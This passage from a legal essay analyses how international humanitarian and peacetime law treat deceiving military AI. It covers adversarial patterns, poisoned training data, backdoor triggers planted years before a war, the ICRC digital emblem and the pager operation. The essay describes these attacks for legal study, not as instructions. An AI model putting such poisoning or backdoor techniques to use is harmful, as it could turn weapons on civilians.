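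The digital emblem was still in development at the end of 2026. The ICRC launched what it calls the operational phase in Geneva on 9 July, but La Télé's *CICR : phase d'opérationnalisation d'un emblème humanitaire numérique* (2026) reported that its director general, Pierre Krähenbühl, said at the launch that no recognised digital emblem yet existed. There was only a prototype, developed with the Swiss university ETH Zurich and others, which still needed testing, standardising and validating. The ICRC had also not decided who would certify organisations as humanitarian. On 2 November it presented the project at an internet conference in Wuzhen, China, according to ICRC's *The Digital Emblem* (2026).

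Technical standards for a digital emblem are taking longer than planned. A working group at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's common rules, must agree on requirements, then an overall design, and then a way to find and check an emblem. The IETF's *Digital Emblems (diem)* set November 2025 for the final call for comments on the requirements, but they were still a draft in July 2026. *Digital International Humanitarian Law Emblems*, from the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, lists a technical report on the subject for January 2028. D'Cunha and Vignati say the ICRC will work with states on writing the emblem into law once the standards are ready.

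Until then, the law on forging a digital emblem is uncertain. The *Tallinn Manual* experts could not agree on whether sending an email from a false "icrc.org" address misuses a protected sign, and a forged marker raises much the same question. If states add the emblem to the protocol, Article 38 should cover its misuse, and nobody would have to decide whether a machine can have "confidence" in the legal sense.

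SecurityWeek, reporting on the ICRC's 2022 study of the idea, said critics also feared that an emblem would point hostile hackers to poorly defended targets, or that hackers would use it to disguise their own operations. The ICRC concluded that the benefits outweighed these risks. It has itself been hacked, in a breach of servers holding data on more than 515,000 vulnerable people, as Seydtaghia (2026) recalls in *ICRC launches a digital emblem*.

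The emblem would mark servers and networks, so it would not help a drone identify an ambulance from camera images. A similar authenticated signal on the ambulance could help, because a deceiver can compute a pattern that a detector classifies as an ambulance but cannot easily forge a digital signature without the key. But an ambulance with a broken transmitter keeps its legal protection, so the drone's software would still have to recognise ambulances by sight and spare them, and a deceiver could still imitate the features the software detects.

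## Who answers for the harm, and what law covers planting in peacetime

A ruse that breaks no rule on perfidy can still get civilians killed. Kwik (2024), in *Is wearing these sunglasses an attack?*, imagines a force that makes an enemy's autonomous weapon classify handbags as rifles near a busy market, so that the weapon fires at shoppers instead of the force's own soldiers. In another version, somebody hands out ordinary-looking bags printed with a pattern that causes the same error, and a gun guarding a base shoots villagers. Because the deceiver fired no shot and the gun's owner never decided to shoot villagers, Kwik worries that each side will call the other the attacker and that neither will take an attacker's precautions.

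### What the law calls an attack

Additional Protocol I defines an attack as an act of violence against the adversary, in offence or defence. Carrying a printed bag is not an act of violence, and neither is putting a false label in a data file. Lawyers had the same difficulty with malware, and increasingly judge an operation by its effects. The *Tallinn Manual on the International Law Applicable to Cyber Warfare* (Schmitt, 2013), the forerunner of the *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, gives the example of hackers who release the water behind a dam. The flood makes this an attack even if the dam's control system is unharmed.

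An operation that only stops something from working is harder to classify. Most of the manual's experts counted this as damage if the repair required new physical parts. They split over cases where reinstalling the operating system would fix the problem, and only a few thought the need to restore data was enough. Repairing a poisoned detector takes clean data and retraining, so most of the experts would probably not have called the poisoning an attack.

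States disagree too about what counts as an attack. Biggio and Kastelic (2026), in *International Humanitarian Law and Cyber Operations*, a study for the UN's disarmament research institute, counted 36 states that had published their views on international law in cyberspace by the end of 2025. Some limit attacks to operations that cause physical harm, others include loss of function, and others want more study. They are also divided over whether data is an "object" that the law can protect. This hardly matters for a purely military detector, which is a lawful target anyway, but it matters more when civilians use the same data.

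### Precautions on each side

Classifying an act as an attack brings extra duties, as Kwik explains.

| Duty | Side that attacks | Other side |
|---|---|---|
| Direct operations only against military targets | Yes | Yes |
| Take constant care to spare civilians | Yes | Yes |
| Protect civilians against the dangers of military operations | Yes | Yes |
| Verify that each target is military | Yes | No |
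| Choose means that minimise civilian harm | Yes | No |
| Call off an attack if the expected civilian harm is excessive | Yes | No |

The last row makes the biggest difference. If the handbag trick is only a ruse, the deceiver does not have to weigh the expected deaths against the military gain, but it still may not use the trick when the weapon will obviously attack people indiscriminately in a crowded street. In statements collected in CCDCOE's *Attack (international humanitarian law)*, the United States adds that cyber operations below the level of an attack must still serve military necessity.

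On the traditional view, whoever fires the weapon is the attacker, even if enemy deception makes it miss. Kwik gives the example of false British intelligence reports in the Second World War, which led German forces to bomb civilian neighbourhoods by mistake. On this view, those raids were still German attacks.

One side's breach of the law does not release the other from its duties. If the enemy deliberately causes a side's automated gun to start shooting at shoppers, that side still has to notice and stop it.

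### Kwik's foreseeability test

Under the *Oslo Manual* of 2020, a non-binding statement of the law by a group of experts, a hacker who takes over a weapon is responsible for its use in proportion to how much and how long the hacker controls it. A printed pattern gives the deceiver only partial control. Responsibility then passes to a deceiver who picks the target, or who intends the weapon to hit civilians or fire indiscriminately. A deceiver who foresees indiscriminate fire but does not intend it breaks only the general duties of care. Boothby, the former RAF legal officer, calls diverting a weapon without choosing a new target a "parry", and thinks it does not make the deceiver an attacker.

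Kwik thinks that a deceiver should take over an attacker's duties whenever it can reasonably foresee violence. He reasons that somebody has to take the precautions that protect civilians. Even a careful owner often cannot notice an imperceptible pattern before it takes effect, but the deceiver knows about it.

| What the deceiver wants the weapon to do | Is the deceiver attacking? |
|---|---|
| Hit the owner's own forces | Yes |
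| Hit civilians | Yes |
| Waste shots on anything else | If harm is reasonably foreseeable |
| Make more mistakes of any kind | If harm is reasonably foreseeable |
| Overlook the deceiver's forces | Usually not |

There is no agreed threshold for "reasonably foreseeable" harm. In Kwik's example of harm that is too remote, poisoning has made a system quicker to fire, but its owner will not use it until next month, at a time and place of the owner's choosing. The deceiver may have failed in its duty of constant care, but it cannot sensibly calculate civilian losses for a battle that nobody has planned.

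### A hidden tank, diverted fire and a backdoor

A patch that hides a tank makes the enemy's weapon less violent, so under this test it is usually not an attack. Kwik accepts that a lawyer who counts serious damage to military capacity as an attack could disagree. The classification matters little, because hiding a tank puts few civilians at risk. If the enemy then lowers the weapon's detection threshold and starts hitting civilian cars, the decision and those attacks are the enemy's own.

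The legal position of a pattern that diverts fire depends on its purpose and location. If the deceiver wants the gun to shoot villagers, it is attacking civilians and its commanders may be guilty of a war crime. If it turns the gun on the owner's command post, the target is lawful, but the deceiver has to weigh the danger to civilians nearby. If it only wants the gun to waste ammunition, the surroundings matter most. Suppose the pattern draws 20 shots, and each has the same independent chance p of hitting a civilian:

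chance that at least one shot hits a civilian = 1 − (1 − p)²⁰

If p is 1% in open country, the result is 18%. If p is 20% beside a market, the result is 99%, and the deceiver could not claim that the harm was unforeseeable. Boothby would probably call the trick a parry in both places.

Under Kwik's test, a side that put a rubber tank beside a block of flats would be attacking the residents, because the decoy also draws fire towards civilians. Yet the treaty lists decoys as lawful ruses, and the usual complaint would be that this side had failed to protect the residents from enemy attacks. Kwik could reply that an owner has some chance of recognising a rubber tank and none of seeing an imperceptible pattern. That is a difference of degree, since a perfect decoy would also be impossible to recognise.

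Kwik thinks ordinary poisoning is less likely than a patch to count as an attack, because so much can happen between the corruption and the battle. He considers a backdoor the most likely of the three, because the deceiver decides when and where to show the trigger. Suppose the neighbour in the border case has taught the owner's drones to report any vehicle with a red stripe as an enemy tank. Nine years later, in wartime, its agents paint the stripe on one of the owner's fuel lorries. The neighbour is then using the owner's drones as its own weapon, and should check who is near the lorry as carefully as if it were firing a missile. But showing the white triangle that hides the neighbour's tanks is no more an attack than sticking on a patch, even though the neighbour corrupted the model in the same way.

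The owner keeps some responsibility in all these cases, but only for tampering it could have foreseen and identified. States must review new weapons for legality before they use them. Kwik thinks an owner who approves a model built from carelessly collected data may have broken this duty. An owner who took every reasonable step and missed a sophisticated backdoor is much harder to blame. Provenance records would be useful evidence because they could show how careful the owner was.

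### What a human check can prevent

Amoroso, Garcia and Tamburrini (2022), in *The Weapon that Mistook a School Bus for an Ostrich*, put more of the burden on the weapon's owner. The title refers to an experiment in which software took slightly altered pictures of school buses for ostriches. No person would make that mistake, so they want a human operator as a "fail-safe" who decides whether force is justified. They build on the ICRC's proposal to ban autonomous weapons that target people or whose effects nobody can sufficiently understand, predict or explain. Because deception can abruptly make a predictable weapon unpredictable, they argue that states should also have to do their best to protect the autonomous weapons that are still allowed from being deceived.

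This weakens one of Kwik's premises. A person watching the gun's video would see villagers carrying bags, even if the pattern on the bags was not visible. An owner who let the gun fire without that check could have caught the error and should share responsibility for the deaths, even if the deceiver was also attacking. The argument is weaker for a gun that has two seconds to stop an incoming rocket. Amoroso and colleagues themselves exempt purely defensive systems that shoot at objects, such as Israel's Iron Dome.

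A human check is also less reliable than the ostrich example suggests, since it seldom catches targets the software missed and some operators approve everything. A deceiver may interfere with the explanations that operators rely on. Amoroso and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers slightly altered a picture of a truck. The software still labelled it a truck, but its explanation pointed only to the cloudy sky behind the truck. An operator reading that might reject a correct detection, and the same technique might make a wrong detection look well founded.

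They also support a "glass box", an idea from the International Committee for Robot Arms Control. Each weapon would automatically record and securely store evidence that operators were properly involved in every use of force, and a treaty body could request that evidence if it suspected a violation. If the record included the weapon's images, it could also help investigators establish whether a pattern had caused a shooting.

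### Corrupted data that civilians also use

The law bans indiscriminate attacks, including those not directed at a military target, those using methods whose effects the attacker cannot limit to such a target, and those likely to cause excessive civilian harm. In his post about poisoned wells in Articles of War's *Year Ahead 2026* (2026), Samuel White thinks data poisoning is especially likely to spread. Sabotaging an armoured vehicle's petrol has few effects on civilians, but armies, companies and public services reuse and share the same data.

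A backdoor that is harmless to civilians when it is in a drone can be deadly when it is in a car. Suppose a carmaker trains its software on the same pictures as the owner's drones, and both overlook any vehicle marked with the white triangle. If a million cars each meet 100 vehicles a day, and one vehicle in 10,000 happens to have a similar mark, the cars overlook 10,000 vehicles a day. If only one vehicle in 100 million has such a mark, they overlook one a day. The neighbour can therefore greatly reduce the danger by choosing a rare trigger, but it can't estimate the remaining danger without knowing who else uses the data.

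In the 2013 *Tallinn Manual*, a hacker who alters a patient's records to harm her is attacking the patient, even if the database is undamaged. By the same reasoning, a deceiver who poisoned a shared medical dataset, expecting patients to receive dangerous doses, would be attacking those patients. Randomly scrambling a shared dataset is the hardest kind of poisoning to justify, because it is meant to corrupt any model trained on the data.

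The ban covers only attacks, so it does not apply to corruption whose violent results nobody could have foreseen. It also protects only civilians, so it does not stop the neighbour from endangering its own allies' soldiers, which is a matter between the allies.

### Planting before a war

All these rules apply only once an armed conflict exists. White points out that the law of armed conflict does not cover a peacetime act just because it causes harm in a later war. Conti, in his Articles of War post, agrees that the law's principles do not legally bind American planners in peacetime, though he wants planners to follow them as policy. Peacetime acts fall under the general law between states, chiefly the bans on force and intervention and the disputed rule on sovereignty.

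The UN Charter bans states from using force against each other except by consent, with the Security Council's authority or in self-defence. In Articles of War's *Lieber Studies Big Data Volume*, the American law professors Gary Corn and Eric Jensen say they think poisoning the data behind China's AI would rarely, if ever, count as force. They note that many lawyers regard Stuxnet, the malware that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, as a use of force, but that no state has done so.

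**Intervention.** A state may not coerce another in matters that the other is entitled to decide for itself. How to equip an army is surely such a matter, so the question is whether poisoning is coercive. Corn and Jensen judge this by the intended outcome, looking for an attempt to dictate the other state's actions or deprive it of a protected choice. If the neighbour told the owner to withdraw its troops or see its detectors fail, that would be coercion. A secret backdoor does not push the owner towards any decision, because the owner does not know about it. It could still be coercive if secretly taking away a working detector deprives the owner of a protected choice. Corn and Jensen find no rule against cyber sabotage as such, and conclude that carefully designed operations could be lawful. One precedent they cite, the Soviet pipeline explosion, probably did not happen as told.

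Rule 4 of the *Tallinn Manual 2.0* forbids cyber operations that violate another state's sovereignty. *Sovereignty in Cyberspace*, by the director of the *Tallinn* project, calls this the most significant red line between lawful and unlawful conduct. *Sovereignty in the Age of Cyber*, by Corn and Robert Taylor, argues that sovereignty is a principle behind other rules and does not forbid anything by itself. *It's the Principle* (2021) applies both views to Glowing Symphony, an American operation that deleted and manipulated data abroad without physical harm. If sovereignty is a binding rule, American officials risked breaking international law by acting without the consent of the countries concerned.

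Governments also differ. In a 2016 speech quoted by Visek (2024) in *International Law and Cyberspace*, Brian Egan, then the State Department's legal adviser, said that remote operations on devices in another country were not a "per se violation", especially if they had little or no effect. The African Union is stricter and, according to Terry (2024) in *Cyber Espionage and Public International Law*, rejects the *Tallinn Manual*'s "relativist" approach to sovereignty.

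The outcome for the neighbour depends on how it gets its pictures into the owner's collection. These answers come from applying the two views to the border case, and no court has tested them.

| Method | If sovereignty is a binding rule | If it is only a principle |
|---|---|---|
| Hack the owner's server and change labels | Probably a breach | No breach by that alone |
| Send an officer to recruit an engineer in the owner's laboratory | Probably a breach | Disputed, as with other spying |
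| Swap pictures on a website hosted in a third country | Possibly a breach against that country | No breach by that alone |
| Parade marked lorries on its own side of the border | No breach | No breach |

The safest method legally is probably also the least effective.

States are responsible for their wrongful acts even when these involve AI (Alternatives Humanitaires, 2026), so the neighbour's government answers for the planting if it is unlawful. It is responsible for its own agencies and for people who act on its instructions, such as a bribed labeller, but not for a sympathiser who acts alone. The owner would have to prove that the labeller acted on the government's instructions, perhaps years after the labeller had left.

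In American law, Title 50 of the US Code defines covert action as activity meant to influence political, economic or military conditions abroad while hiding the government's role. The president must approve it in a written finding, and Congress must be notified. Conti thinks that poisoning fits this definition, and cites the 2011 raid on Osama bin Laden's compound as a precedent for military support to covert action. White reports that Major Emily Bobenrieth, a military lawyer, concluded instead that data poisoning falls into a legal gap. Title 50 settles only who in Washington must approve an operation. Presidential approval does not make the operation lawful towards China, and Chinese courts could still punish the engineer as a spy.

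### The planting or the trigger

The 2013 *Tallinn Manual* discusses a similar problem of timing. Most of its experts thought that planting time-delayed malware, or building in a defect at the factory, is already an attack if its author intends enough harm, even if nothing ever sets it off. A minority thought that no attack takes place until something activates the malware. The majority relied on an analogy with landmines, since the negotiators of Additional Protocol I had generally felt that an attack occurs as soon as a laid mine directly endangers somebody.

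The mine analogy fits a backdoor badly, because a buried mine endangers the next person who walks past, while a corrupted picture endangers nobody until its owner trains a model on it, puts the model in a weapon and deploys the weapon in war. If the neighbour planted the picture in peacetime, the law of attack would not apply even on the majority's view, because there was no armed conflict.

The better answer is to judge planting a backdoor and triggering it separately, each by the law in force at the time. Peacetime law covers the planting. Showing the trigger in a war is a new act, and the law of armed conflict covers it however old the backdoor is. This leaves a gap when the deceiver does nothing during the war. If a school bus happens to have a red stripe and the owner's drones attack it, the neighbour's only act was planting the backdoor nine years earlier. One could argue that the duty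 of constant care requires a government to warn somebody if it knows its backdoor endangers buses, but none of these lawyers makes that argument.

White proposes to fill the gap with the Martens Clause, a provision in treaties on war that protects people under humanitarian principles in cases the treaties do not cover. He would ask whether the deceiver could foresee harm, whether civilians depend on the data and whether anyone could undo the corruption. White concedes that most lawyers think the clause applies only in war, and that it would not produce precise rules.

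### The exploding pagers

Israel's pager operation against Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed movement, is the closest recent case of a state preparing harm through a supply chain. *Well, it Depends* (Articles of War, 2024), by the Israeli law professors Amichai Cohen and Yuval Shany, summarises the press reports. Hezbollah was giving up mobile phones because it feared Israeli monitoring. Israeli intelligence set up a Hungarian shell company licensed to make a Taiwanese firm's pagers, and Hezbollah ordered 5,000, which arrived with explosive in their batteries. On 17 September 2024 a coded message set them off, and hundreds of walkie-talkies exploded the next day. More than 30 people died, including two children, and thousands were injured. Israel had not acknowledged the operation when the article was written.

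One dispute is whether the weapon itself was legal. Article 7(2) of Amended Protocol II, a treaty on mines and booby-traps that binds Israel, prohibits booby-traps "in the form of apparently harmless portable objects" that are specifically designed and constructed to contain explosive. Boothby provisionally concluded in Articles of War's *Exploding Pagers and the Law* (2024) that the pagers broke this rule. In Just Security's *Article 7(2) of Amended Protocol II on Conventional Weapons*, Brian Finucane of the International Crisis Group sees a "strong basis" for the same conclusion. The United States reads the rule as banning mass-produced booby-traps but letting soldiers improvise them in the field. Finucane argues that thousands of purpose-built batteries would be prohibited under that reading.

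Cohen and Shany doubt that the rule covers military equipment. They found an early draft from four countries, including Britain and France, that expressly excluded such equipment. The draft could count against their view, since the final text has no such exception. They also think the treaty may not cover devices that reach their victims by commercial shipping.

A backdoor contains no explosive, so Article 7(2) would not apply to it. The dispute over targeting is more relevant, because nobody in Israel could see who was holding each pager. Cohen and Shany assume that nearly all the holders were fighters. They compare a possible 5% to 10% share of civilian holders, or 250 to 500 people for 5,000 pagers, with the error rate of a good missile. They still consider the operation proportionate, on the facts then known, because it wrecked Hezbollah's communications and disabled many of its fighters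 at once. Boothby thought it reasonable to expect military users to have the pagers, but worried that the planners might not have properly considered the people nearby. *Is it Cake?* (Opinio Juris, 2024) also assumes that the targets were fighters, but acknowledges that others can dispute this.

These lawyers judged the explosions and, for the treaty ban, how the devices were built. None treated the planting as a separate attack, although Hezbollah may have had the walkie-talkies since about 2015, years before the fighting that began in October 2023. That supports judging a backdoor by the act of triggering it.

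Finucane cites American officials who said that Israel set off the explosions when it did because it feared Hezbollah had discovered the devices and that it had to "use or lose" them. A state that suspected the enemy was about to find its backdoor would be under the same pressure to act, and would have less time to check who was near the trigger.
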